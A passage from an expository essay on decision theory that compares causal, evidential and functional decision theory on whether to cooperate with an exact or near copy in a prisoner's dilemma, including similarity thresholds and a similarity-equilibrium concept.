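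A follower of CDT also predicts the same words on both whiteboards, so no experiment with the whiteboards can settle the dispute between CDT and its rivals. She accepts that the copy will do whatever she does, and denies only that she should therefore count the copy's act among the results of her own.

Another objection in the essay is that CDT makes the system compare the wrong numbers. If the system is 99 per cent sure that its copy will defect, cooperation is worth $10,000 under CDT. But if the system cooperates, it is certain to receive a million. The objection is correct if the $10,000 is meant to forecast what the system will have after cooperating. A follower of CDT instead uses it to estimate what cooperating *would* bring, holding fixed whatever the copy does, and that estimate can differ from the forecast.

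### What would have happened otherwise

Lewis defends defection on this ground. However alike the players are, and however certain they are that their choices will match, a player who defects does better than she would have by cooperating, because the other's choice would have been the same either way. A player who defected and got $1,000 would have got nothing if she had cooperated.

*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses Germany's wartime attempt to build nuclear weapons to illustrate two ways of supposing that something is true. If the attempt *had* succeeded in 1944, Hitler would probably have used the weapons. But if we suppose that it *did* succeed, we still know that he never used any, so we conclude that something must have stopped him, perhaps sabotage. EDT uses the second kind of supposition, so if we suppose that the player did cooperate, we conclude that her copy did too.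 CDT uses the first kind. To work out what would have happened if she had cooperated, Lewis leaves everything outside her influence as it was, including the copy's defection.

Defenders of cooperation can accept the distinction and still disagree with Lewis, because Leslie's claim about his double is a counterfactual of the same kind. Leslie says that if he were to throw, his double would too, while Lewis says that if the player had chosen differently, the other player would not have. Determinism explains how both can seem right. In a deterministic world, a different choice requires either a different past or a small breach of the laws of nature. If the breach occurs only in the player's room, the copy's choice stays the same, as Lewis claims. If the past was different, it was different for the copy too, so the copy's choice also changes. The textbook's rule for counterfactuals is to keep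 the world the same up to the relevant time and then depart from it as little as possible, which favours Lewis. Leslie's side can object that after a breach in one room the players would no longer be copies, so Lewis's comparison no longer applies to the original case.

The same chapter defends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box. She would advise taking both whether it is full or empty, so the player can follow her advice without hearing it. Similarly, a friend who had seen the copy's choice would always recommend defecting. But if she told the player and not the copy, the two would have different inputs and might stop making the same choice. Her advice is sound for a player who hears it, but defenders of cooperation deny that it is sound for a player who is still in exactly the same position as her copy. A follower of CDT will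 answer that the friend's silence does not affect which act has the higher payoff.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

If many pairs of exact copies who want only money play Lewis's game, every cooperator leaves with a million dollars and every defector with a thousand. A natural question is why the defectors end up poorer if defecting is rational.

The standard reply is that the cooperators had better options, as the table shows when it holds each copy's choice fixed.

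| | What the copy did | Cooperating would pay | Defecting would pay | What the player got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | Cooperated | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| **Defector** | Defected | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

On this reading, the defector took the better of two poor options, and the cooperator took the worse of two excellent ones. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* supports the reply with an analogy involving two buttons, marked "blonde" and "dark". A blonde person who presses "blonde" gets a million, and a dark-haired person who presses "dark" gets a thousand. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" leaves rich, but a dark-haired person has no reason to press it, because she never had a chance of the million.

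The analogy shows that the richer group need not have chosen better. It is less effective against EDT, because people usually know their hair colour. A player who knows she has dark hair learns nothing about her prospects from pressing "blonde", so EDT also advises her to press "dark". In the copy case, the player knows no such fact in advance. Another instance of the decision she is now making determines her options, and she learns its outcome by deciding.

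Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a problem is unfair only if it penalises an agent for how it makes decisions. They imagine a predictor that pays only agents who follow the rule of always choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Those agents' wealth would not be evidence that the rule is good. Newcomb's predictor responds to what people choose, however they arrive at it. The copy case looks at least as fair, since nobody in it rewards or punishes anyone's way of thinking.

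That answers the suggestion that someone has rigged the game against CDT, but not the causal theorist's main point, that comparing players who faced different options is the wrong way to test a choice. She would rather be a cooperator, and may wish she had become one before the authorities made the copy. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against her theory, since CDT can advise an agent to stop using CDT in future dilemmas of this sort but to keep using it in any that have already begun. Some causal theorists accept this and say it can be rational to make oneself choose irrationally later. Others argue that CDT, correctly applied, can recommend cooperating with a copy in the first place.

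### The same answer for different reasons

EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating with an exact copy, but for different reasons. A player who follows EDT cooperates because her cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too, whatever the source of the correlation. A player who follows FDT cooperates because the same procedure produces both acts, and she ignores correlations that arise in other ways. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the one in Paris had been green, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. But if both are working out the same sum, they cannot correctly show different answers.

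The two theories give different advice about a blackmail letter. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. He then writes that he has sent the letter only because exactly one of these is true: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying means that there are no termites, and refusing means that there are. EDT therefore assigns an expected loss of $1,000 to paying and $1,000,000 to refusing, and recommends that she pay.

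CDT advises her to refuse, because paying cannot remove termites. FDT also advises refusing, although it agrees with EDT about the copy. If her decision procedure returned "pay", she would receive the letter only when the house was sound, and if it returned "refuse", only when the house was infested. The procedure therefore affects when she receives the letter, but not whether the house has termites.

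Leslie limits quasi-causation in a similar way. If a gene causes both smoking and a disease, he says, one twin's smoking does not quasi-cause the other twin's disease. One twin's behaviour can quasi-cause the other's behaviour, but not the shared factors that produce both.

The usual complaint about EDT is that its followers "manage the news", choosing acts for what they indicate about matters already settled, as when they pay the blackmailer. FDT's followers do not pay, so someone who rejects EDT for this reason still has to answer FDT's case for cooperating.

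EDT also has a technical difficulty that FDT avoids. A player who is certain that she will defect assigns cooperation a probability of zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability leaves her expected payoff for cooperating undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent with such extreme beliefs about herself can do anything under EDT. A follower of FDT hypothetically sets the output of her decision procedure, as a follower of CDT hypothetically sets her act, so she can evaluate an option she is sure she will not take.

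### An output the procedure does not give

FDT avoids that difficulty only by raising another, which is the main objection to it. A deterministic procedure with a given input has only one logically possible output. If the player's procedure returns "cooperate", it is as impossible for it to return "defect" as it is for 6288 + 1048 to equal something other than 7336. To compare her options, the player has to work out what would happen if a logical falsehood were true.

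On the standard account of counterfactuals, which Lewis helped to develop, any conditional that starts from an impossibility is trivially true. If the procedure in fact returns "cooperate", it is then true that each player would get $1,000 if it returned "defect", and also true that each would get a billion. FDT has to accept the first conditional and reject the second. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory theory of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formal version of FDT assumes a diagram of which facts depend on the procedure's output, and they know of no general method for drawing it.

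The player could instead ask what would happen if she used a *different* procedure, which involves no contradiction. But this gives the wrong comparison for an exact copy, because changing only her own procedure leaves the copy running the old one. To preserve the match, she would have to imagine that the copy's old procedure also gives the new output, which is again impossible.

Their defence is that people manage this kind of reasoning anyway. Mathematicians work out what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is contradictory. This comparison helps while the player is undecided, since she does not yet know which of her two suppositions is impossible. It helps less once she has decided and wants to explain why defecting *would have been* worse, because she then knows which supposition is false, unlike the mathematicians.

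Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT has the same problem. A deterministic player can physically perform only one act, so a follower of CDT also has to imagine something that cannot happen. The parallel holds only partly, because an act that the past and the laws of nature rule out can still be described without contradiction, and philosophers have worked-out theories of what would follow from it.

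For an exact copy, the objection weakens FDT as a general theory more than it weakens FDT's advice. Both players run the same procedure on the same input, so it is hard to see how the output could vary in one room and not in the other. The missing theory matters more when the other player's procedure is only similar, because the description of the case doesn't specify how much of that procedure should change. Even with an exact copy, though, a follower of CDT can reject this reasoning from the start. She agrees that one procedure produces both choices, but she is deciding whether to pick up the thousand dollars in her own room, and the copy's choice does not depend on that.

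## Can a causal decision theorist have reason to cooperate with an exact copy?

A follower of CDT defects against her copy because she cannot influence what it does. Some philosophers accept CDT and still think it can favour cooperation, but they have to add a premise about which player she is, what would have happened if she had chosen differently, who is doing the choosing, or when she makes her decision.

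### Not knowing which copy one is

Scott Aaronson, Radford Neal and others suggested in the 2000s that the predictor in Newcomb's problem might work by simulating the player. The simulated player would have the same thoughts as the real one, so neither could tell which she was. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate the payoffs for a player who thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real player's box. If she is the real player, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better on average by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. CDT recommends it because of what her act might cause, without using the correlation between the two players' choices.

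Copying can produce the same self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several indistinguishable agents one is. Suppose someone copies Ann while she sleeps, and two players wake in identical rooms to play Lewis's game. One has Ann's original body and the other a new one. Neither can tell which she has, so each gives even odds to being the original. The table shows how much a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting, depending on whose money she cares about.

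| Whose money she cares about | If she is the original | If she is the copy | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own, whichever player she is | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| The original Ann's | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$499,500 |
| Both players' equally | +$999,000 | +$999,000 | +$999,000 |

If she wants money for whichever player she is, CDT still recommends defecting despite her uncertainty, because cooperating costs her $1,000 in either room. Newcomb's problem is different because a simulation has no money of its own to lose, so it is natural to suppose it cares about the real player's money.

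Suppose a causal decision theorist cares about the person who existed before the copying, and thinks of that person as whoever still has the original body. CDT then recommends cooperating, and her probability of being the copy only has to exceed c/(b + c), which is about one in a thousand in Lewis's game and one in three in the small game.

The best reply is that a player who wants the original Ann to be rich is not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the other player wants the same thing and their interests don't conflict. The same is true if she thinks the earlier Ann survives as both players and cares about both equally. In either case she cooperates for the ordinary reason that she would rather give a million than take a thousand, whether or not she knows which player she is.

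An exact copy of Ann shares all of her desires, but if Ann wants money for herself, the copy wants money for itself and need not want Ann to be rich. In the usual version of the case, both players are selfish in this way, so self-locating uncertainty gives a follower of CDT no reason to cooperate.

### Matching the best policy in advance

Cooper and colleagues consider problems in which only one person's payoff counts, so this objection does not affect their mathematics. They ask whether CDT, combined with suitable beliefs about which player one is, can agree with the policy that would have been best in advance. That is the policy, possibly randomized, with the highest expected payoff given that the agent follows it.

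The result depends on how the agent forms those beliefs. Suppose Newcomb's predictor is 75 per cent accurate because it first tosses a coin. On tails, it simulates the player and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes one box. On heads, it fills the box at random. An agent facing the boxes could be the real player after heads, the real player after tails, or the simulation after tails. Under halfing, the agent assigns a probability of one half to heads and a quarter to being the simulation. Under thirding, it assigns a third to each of the three positions.

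Thirding and halfing both favour taking one box when the possible prize in it is a million dollars, but they disagree when it is $2,500. Judged in advance, one-boxing for the smaller prize is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875, and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625. A follower of CDT who accepts thirding also prefers one-boxing, expecting to gain 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $167, while one who accepts halfing expects to lose $125 by it.

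The general form of thirding assigns each position a probability proportional to the expected number of agents in it. In 1997 Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved that if every other player is an exact copy, the best policy to choose in advance is always compatible with CDT plus this rule. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to players who only partly resemble the agent, provided that their chances of choosing each act vary smoothly with hers. In their version, the agent gives more weight to being a player who responds strongly to her policy.

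A policy is "compatible" with CDT here if, when the agent expects to follow it, no other act looks better to her. A compatible policy can still be worse than another, as a simplified version of one of their examples shows. Dorothea plays against her exact copy Theodora, and both care only about Dorothea's payoff. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If she does, Dorothea's payoff rises by 3. Dorothea's own cooperation lowers it by 2. Dorothea gets 3 if they always cooperate and 2 if they always defect.

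A player in this game cannot tell whether she is Dorothea, Theodora choosing for the first time or Theodora choosing for the second, so she assigns each possibility a probability of 1/3. If she expects to cooperate every time, cooperating now is better by 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 2, or 4/3. But if she expects to defect every time, cooperating now gains nothing if she is Theodora, because her other choice will be to defect, and loses 2 if she is Dorothea. Universal defection is therefore also compatible with CDT. In the original example, where Theodora is only similar to Dorothea, CDT is even compatible with the worst available policy, cooperating about 36 per cent of the time. Lewis's game does not have this problem, because each act there adds or removes the same amount whatever the other player does.

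The match can fail altogether if the other player's behaviour jumps, for example if she cooperates only when Dorothea is *certain* to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some problems with jumps, no reasonable beliefs about one's location make the best policy compatible with CDT. Beliefs count as reasonable if they give some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise. Cooper and colleagues also assume that the players randomise independently, and show that their results require this assumption. Two programs that draw on the same list of random numbers would violate it.

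A more ordinary problem arises if the twins wear different-coloured shoes. A player who knows that the original Ann wore red can look down and tell which one she is. She then has no self-locating reason to cooperate, although the two may be just as likely as before to choose alike. To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues allow a player to assign some probability to being someone whose observations differ from hers. This preserves the mathematical result, but it is hard to see why someone looking at her own red shoes should think she might be the person in blue ones.

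### If the past had been different

A selfish player who knows which one she is needs another reason to cooperate. Determinism may give her one. She and the copy share a past, so if a different choice by her would have required a different past, the copy might have chosen differently too.

Hedden (2023), in *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that people should evaluate an act by what would probably happen if they performed it, which can differ from what the act would cause. Under determinism, for example, either the past or the laws would have been different if a person had acted differently, although nobody can cause such a difference. If a copy's choice would likewise have been different if the player had chosen differently, his theory recommends cooperating.

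Leslie and Lewis disagree about whether the copy's choice depends on hers in this way. Gallow argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that CDT has always used counterfactuals of Lewis's kind, which hold everything fixed except the choice and whatever it influences. Hedden calls such counterfactuals "standard" and denies only that they are causal, so a follower of his theory may well defect too.

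In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga (2021) shows that determinism makes it hard to hold fixed everything an agent cannot influence. He imagines someone fairly confident of a deterministic physical theory, D. In one problem, she bets on D by raising her hand or against it by keeping her hand down. In another, she gets a small prize for keeping her hand down and a large prize if H is true, where H is the proposition that the state of the world in 1900, together with D, implies that she raises her hand now. A causal decision theorist thinks she should raise her hand in the first problem, because D is probably true, but keep it down in the second, because she cannot influence what happened in 1900.

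Elga proves that a theory that evaluates each act by supposing that she performs it cannot give both pieces of advice in every such case. If her hand is up and D is true, H must be true. If her hand is down and H is true, D must be false. To prefer keeping her hand down whatever the sizes of the prizes, she must think H at least as probable supposing her hand is down as supposing it is up. So D is at least as likely to be false supposing her hand is down as to be true supposing it is up, which makes betting on D no better than betting against it.

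One response is to keep the laws fixed and let the past vary with the act, as the philosopher Cian Dorr does. The person then raises her hand in both problems. Someone who accepts this can no longer treat the past she shares with her copy as fixed, but it does not yet follow that she should cooperate. The past might have differed only in the positions of a few particles that later disturbed the player's brain and never reached the copy, in which case the copy would still have defected. To exclude this, a defender of cooperation has to stipulate that the two would still have been exact copies, because determinism alone does not guarantee it.

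Wolfgang Schwarz raises a more basic objection to Dorr's approach. Even if the past would have been better had someone acted differently, it would not have been better *because* of her act, so it is unclear why this should count in the act's favour. Similarly, a causal decision theorist can grant that the million would have been there if she had cooperated but deny that this is a reason to cooperate, since her cooperation would not have put it there.

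Other causal theorists try to avoid the dilemma without letting the past vary. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, offers an account of counterfactuals on which neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe would have been different. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, questions Elga's assumption that the player brings the same probabilities to both problems. The problems offer different prizes, and thinking about the prizes can change how likely she thinks she is to raise her hand, and so how likely she thinks H is. Similarly, as a player facing a copy becomes more inclined to cooperate, she becomes more confident that the copy will too. But under CDT defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating however confident she is, so Fusco's defence does not change the advice about copies.

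Boris Kment's proposal in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* may come closer to giving a causal theorist a reason to cooperate. It compares acts across possible situations that match the actual one in every fact the decision does not affect. As Elga summarises it, the player evaluates each act on the assumption that performing it is compatible with all those facts. If she knows that her world is deterministic, cooperating is compatible with the actual past and laws only if they lead her to cooperate, in which case they also lead her exact copy to cooperate. Under this rule, cooperating therefore seems to be worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. But if her choice could go either way given the past, both acts would be compatible with whatever the copy does, and the usual case for defecting would return.

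### One choice in two rooms

The player could also regard the copy as herself. If she identifies with the computation that produces her decision rather than with one body, she chooses in both rooms. The copy's act is then part of what she chooses, so CDT gives her no reason to hold it fixed. She can either cooperate in both rooms or defect in both.

Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, treats the decision-maker roughly as a computational process and derives mutual cooperation in the one-shot dilemma. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares (2020), argues more modestly that the match between twins is not spurious, so a player should account for it when she considers what would happen if she acted differently. Cooper and colleagues contrast such views with the self-locating argument, in which a player is unsure which copy she is and thinks that she affects one room or the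 other. If she is the computation, she affects both rooms at once.

If she is the computation, though, it seems that the money in both rooms is hers. She then gets $2,000,000 by cooperating and $2,000 by defecting, and there is no dilemma, because there is no other player. The dilemma remains only if she says that she makes the choice in both rooms but receives the money in one. That is not contradictory, but "I" then means the computation in "I choose" and a single body in "I get paid".

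Even a slight difference between the rooms raises a further problem. Suppose the clock in one room is a second fast. If a computation consists of a program and its inputs, the rooms now contain two different computations, and the copy is again a separate agent. Under CDT, a $999,000 advantage for cooperating then becomes a $1,000 advantage for defecting, even though the clock has almost no effect on what either player does. If the computation is the program alone, the player can still be the same agent in both rooms. But a program can give different outputs for different inputs, so she may no longer be making a single choice.

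She could reply that only differences relevant to the decision matter. But identity is all or nothing, so it doesn't fit differences that can be more or less relevant. Suppose a hundred players stand in a row, each reasoning almost like the next, though the players at the two ends reason quite differently. If every pair of neighbours counts as one chooser, the players at the two ends must be one chooser too. EDT avoids this problem because a correlation can weaken gradually.

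### When the decision is the common cause

Wolfgang Spohn treats the players as separate people and looks for an ordinary cause of both their acts. He had defended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem since 1976, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) he argues that followers of CDT should take only one. He distinguishes a decision from the act that carries it out. Causal models of a choice usually begin with the act, but Spohn adds the decision as an earlier event that can also have other effects.

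Spohn introduces the idea with a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make her ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention at midnight, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to. Spohn answers that a firm decision before midnight causes both the payment and the drinking. The $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness, so she should decide to drink, and at noon she should do so without reconsidering.

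Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, the player's decision may cause both the prediction and her act. If so, deciding to take only the opaque box causes the predictor to put a million dollars in it. A model that leaves out the decision must still represent the connection between act and prediction, and Spohn does so with an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow means only that the two have a common cause, even though it looks like backward causation.

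Spohn still does not follow EDT. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he sees no point in abstaining. But if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would not want to smoke and so would not smoke. The philosopher Ellery Eells had drawn a different diagram for Newcomb's problem, in which some earlier factor causes both the prediction and the decision. In his diagram, a player who already knows her decision learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she should take both boxes.

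In earlier work, Spohn extended his argument to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Whether it applies to copies depends on when the decision is made. If Ann decides before the copying, her decision is a common cause of both players' actions, and deciding to cooperate has excellent effects. If the players wake up undecided and deliberate in separate rooms, they make two decisions, and neither causes the other. Ann's earlier state of mind causes both. This is the causal structure in Eells's diagram, and CDT recommends defecting.

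The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem, where the player may never have heard of the boxes until she stands in front of them. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one box all along, by being rational, and that she discovers this when she deliberates. He compares this commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without having considered it. He concedes that this "may be the weak part" of his account.

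This suggestion fits copies better than most cases, since an exact copy inherits every commitment Ann had, including those she never noticed. But a player who discovers an old commitment is learning about the past, and is not clearly choosing anything. If she can still reconsider, doing so would gain her $1,000, according to CDT. Spohn replies that someone who thinks she might reconsider has not really decided. If he is right, his argument shows the value of deciding before the copying, but does not help a player who wakes up undecided.

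### Binding both successors in advance

Followers of CDT and their critics agree that committing to cooperate before being copied can be worthwhile. Before Ann is copied, her acts can affect both players who will wake up. If she does nothing and both follow CDT, each gets $1,000. If she can make them both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. Even if she cares about only one of them, she gains $999,000, so CDT recommends paying any amount less than that to arrange it.

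Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, imagines a building full of unusual electrical outlets, each of which predicts whether a passer-by will touch it. If it predicts that they will, they get a shock for touching it and a slightly worse one for not touching it. If it predicts that they won't, they hear a pleasant tune if they touch it. A professor who follows CDT keeps touching the outlets and getting shocked. Elga lists several replies that causal theorists could make. One is that everyone should agree that a person who expects to meet many such outlets would benefit from becoming someone who leaves them alone. On this reply, the professor may be foolish not to change himself, but that does not count against CDT, because changing would have been the rational choice by CDT's own standard.

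Intending to cooperate is not enough for Ann, because a successor who still follows CDT will wake up, see that cooperating costs her $1,000, and defect. Ann could instead sign a contract that fines each successor more than $1,000 for defecting, which makes cooperation the dominant act. She could also change how she makes decisions before she is copied, so that her successors inherit the change.

If she thinks she is equally likely to wake up as either player, binding both to cooperate is worth $1,000,000 to her, while binding only the copy is worth $500,500 on average. Binding only the copy is best if she cares about nobody but the player with her original body, who can then defect against a copy that has to cooperate and get $1,001,000.

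The commitment has to come before whatever links the two choices. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a predictor that reads the player's DNA at birth. Committing to one box after that has no effect on the prediction, so CDT still recommends taking both. Similarly, after the copying, a player can bind only herself, which costs her $1,000 and doesn't change the copy's choice. The copy will consider the same contract and sign it if she does, but CDT gives that correlation no more weight here than in the original choice. She can agree that Ann should have signed and still have no causal reason to sign now, because her signature, unlike Ann's, would not bind the other player.

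## How similar must the other player be before cooperation pays?

A follower of EDT who plays against an exact copy compares only two outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A near copy might choose differently from her, so she has to consider all four outcomes. Her decision then depends on how strongly her choice indicates the other player's, and on how far apart the payoffs are.

### The condition under EDT

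Let x be the probability that the other player cooperates given that she cooperates, and y the probability that the other cooperates given that she defects. Her two expected payoffs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in general form, are then:

- Cooperate: x × R + (1 − x) × S
- Defect: y × T + (1 − y) × P

The simplest case is one in which the other player is equally likely to match her whichever act she chooses. A single matching probability, p, then describes the pair, with x = p and y = 1 − p. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when p × (R − P) is greater than (1 − p) × (T − S), which rearranges to:

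p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

R − P is how much better a player does when both cooperate than when both defect. T − S is the difference between what a player gets by defecting against a cooperator and by cooperating against a defector. The larger T − S is, the more confident a player must be that the other will make the same choice before cooperating.

| | T − S | R − P | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
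| **Lewis's game** | $1,001,000 | $999,000 | .5005 |
| **Small game** | 3 | 1 | .75 |
| **Hofstadter's jail terms** | 5 years | 2 years | .714 |

If the other player is 80 per cent likely to match her choice, she has a higher expected score from cooperating than from defecting in all three games. In the small game, she expects 1.6 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. If the likelihood falls to 70 per cent, she expects 1.4 points from cooperating and 1.6 from defecting.

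In Lewis's game and the small game, cooperating always costs the player c and always gives the other player b, so the condition is simpler. She expects x × b if she cooperates and y × b + c if she defects. Cooperating is better when (x − y) × b is greater than c. The difference x − y is the evidential difference, Δ, so the condition is:

Δ > c/b

For cooperation to pay, Δ must exceed .001 in Lewis's game and .5 in the small one. This version of the threshold does not assume that the other player is as likely to match cooperation as defection. Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology has the same form, with genetic relatedness in place of Δ. The similarity threshold that Ilan Fischer proposed for human players is the fraction given above for p.

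Lewis's average reliability is the mean of x and 1 − y, which equals (1 + Δ)/2. His threshold is (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, which is c/b. His .5005 and the .001 above are therefore the same condition. He adds that r may be somewhat higher if each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. If a million dollars were worth only a hundred times as much to the player as a thousand, the average would have to exceed .505.

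### What "50 per cent similar" means

When a match is equally likely whether the player cooperates or defects, p = (1 + Δ)/2. A Δ of .5 is then the same as a matching probability of .75, so the threshold for the small game can be given as either 50 or 75 per cent. If someone tells the player that the other is "50 per cent similar" to her, this could mean at least three things.

| If the other player... | x | y | Δ | Average chance of a match |
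|---|---|---|---|---|
| follows her reasoning half the time and otherwise tosses a coin | .75 | .25 | .5 | .75 |
| follows her reasoning half the time and otherwise defects | .5 | 0 | .5 | .75 |
| does the same as her half the time and otherwise does the opposite | .5 | .5 | 0 | .5 |

In the first two rows she is exactly at the threshold for the small game. The other player's independent choices don't affect Δ, because they add the same amount to x and to y. In the last row her choice is no evidence about the other's, so she should defect in any prisoner's dilemma. In the first row, half of the coin tosses match her choice by chance, which accounts for the difference between .5 and .75.

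### When the two probabilities differ

The probability a player assigns to a match may depend heavily on which act she is considering. Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) describes a predictor in Newcomb's problem who is right about only 20 per cent of the people who take one box, but about 90 per cent of those who take both. The equivalent partner in Lewis's game cooperates with probability .2 if the player cooperates and .1 if she defects. Cooperating is then worth $200,000 and defecting $101,000, so EDT recommends cooperating, although she will probably leave with nothing. Neal doubts that every supporter of EDT would take one box on these terms, and suspects that they would be more willing to cooperate in the matching dilemma. A Δ of .1 is far too low for cooperation to pay in the small game, where cooperating with the same partner is worth 0.4 and defecting 1.2.

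Δ alone doesn't settle whether to cooperate when what a player loses by cooperating depends on what the other player does. In Hofstadter's jail-term version, for example, confessing saves one more year if the accomplice stays silent than if he confesses. Take two prisoners who both have a Δ of .4. The first thinks her accomplice has a 40 per cent chance of staying silent if she does and no chance if she confesses. She expects 3.8 years for silence and 4 for confessing, so she stays silent. The second thinks her accomplice is certain to stay silent if she does and 60 per cent likely to if she confesses. She expects 2 years for silence and 1.6 for confessing, so she confesses. Her accomplice is more likely than the first prisoner's to stay silent whichever she chooses, so she has more to gain by exploiting him.

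### Why a record of matching proves little

Counting how often similar pairs have chosen alike gives a poor estimate of p if nearly everyone defects. Suppose that in 10,000 pairs each player cooperates 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other.

| | Second player cooperated | Second player defected |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperated** | 25 | 475 |
| **First player defected** | 475 | 9,025 |

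The players matched in 9,050 pairs, or 90.5 per cent, well above the .75 that the small game seems to require. But 5 per cent of the cooperators (25 out of 500) and 5 per cent of the defectors (475 out of 9,500) had a cooperating partner, so Δ is zero. A player who used .905 as p in the formula would expect 1.81 points from cooperating but would average 0.1. Neal notes that Isaac Levi made the corresponding point about Newcomb's problem in 1975. A predictor can have a high overall score without being reliable about both kinds of chooser, if one kind is rare.

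A record in which both players always choose the same way can be just as uninformative. If two exact copies defect in every game, the record shows no correlation, because neither choice varies. Oesterheld concludes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that talk of correlated decisions makes sense only if probabilities are degrees of belief. Before the player decides, x and y describe what she would infer from each decision. For copies, she can base x and y on how the copies came about. She can base them on a record only if it includes enough cooperators to compare with the defectors.

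### How much a stranger's choice resembles one's own

Two people who know nothing about each other may still have a positive Δ. In Neal's example, Alice and Sue are embezzlers who face Lewis's payoffs. Alice thinks she is typical of people in her position and knows only that Sue is one of them. She does not know what fraction of such people cooperate, so her own choice counts as one more observation. If her background knowledge amounts to having seen n earlier players, half of whom cooperated, her Δ is 1/(n + 1). With n = 10, she would put Sue's chance of cooperating at 6/11 if she cooperated herself and 5/11 if she defected.

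Under EDT, Alice should therefore cooperate with a stranger in Lewis's game unless she already has as much information as about a thousand earlier cases would provide. In the small game, two earlier cases are enough to rule out cooperation, because they reduce her Δ to one third. If she knows the exact rate and believes that everyone chooses independently at that rate, her own decision gives her no evidence about Sue's, so Δ is zero in both games. Lewis's remark that a poor replica will do thus depends heavily on his choice of a million dollars for the benefit and a thousand for the sacrifice. When the sacrifice is half as large as the benefit, a player needs a partner who has much more in common with her than membership of the same population.

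### An equilibrium for similar players

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into an equilibrium concept, mainly to describe how language models choose when told how similar another player is.

The definition of similarity equilibrium applies to symmetric games, in which players have the same options and any two players would swap payoffs if they swapped strategies. All players start with the same strategy, which may be a random mixture of acts. A player considering a switch assumes that each other player will make the same switch with probability σ and will otherwise keep the original strategy. The original strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no switch raises the player's expected payoff under this assumption.

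At σ = 0 the others keep their strategies whatever she does, and the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. At σ = 1 they all switch with her, so a strategy is an equilibrium only if the players could not get more by all following a different one. With Lewis's payoffs or those of the small game, exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma must therefore cooperate in equilibrium.

The threshold for the small game comes from testing the two pure strategies. If both players are defecting, each gets 1. A player who switches to cooperation gets 2 if the other switches too and 0 if not, so she expects 2σ, which is more than 1 when σ is above one half. If both are cooperating, each gets 2. A player who switches to defection expects σ × 1 + (1 − σ) × 3, or 3 − 2σ, which is more than 2 when σ is below one half. Joint cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium when σ is above one half, and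 joint defection is the only one when σ is below it. At exactly one half, every strategy is an equilibrium. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten doesn't change the threshold, but raising the benefit of cooperation from 2 to 5 or 10, while keeping its cost at 1, lowers it to one fifth or one tenth. These thresholds again equal c/b, because σ plays the same role as Δ.

The switch is less abrupt when what a player loses by cooperating depends on what the other player does. With Hofstadter's jail terms, both prisoners confess under the definition when σ is below one quarter and stay silent when it is above two thirds. Between those values they randomise, and their chance of staying silent rises with σ. For example, it is two thirds when σ is one half.

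Some games have no similarity equilibrium when σ is strictly between 0 and 1. Kundu and colleagues give the example of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player gets 1 for a tie, 2 for a win and −2 for a loss. If both play rock, a player who switches to paper gets 2 if the other stays with rock and 1 if the other follows, so on average she does better than the 1 she gets now. If both mix the three moves evenly, each expects 1/3. A player who switches to rock still expects 1/3 if the other keeps mixing, but gets 1 if the other follows, so she again gains by switching. No other mixture is an equilibrium either.

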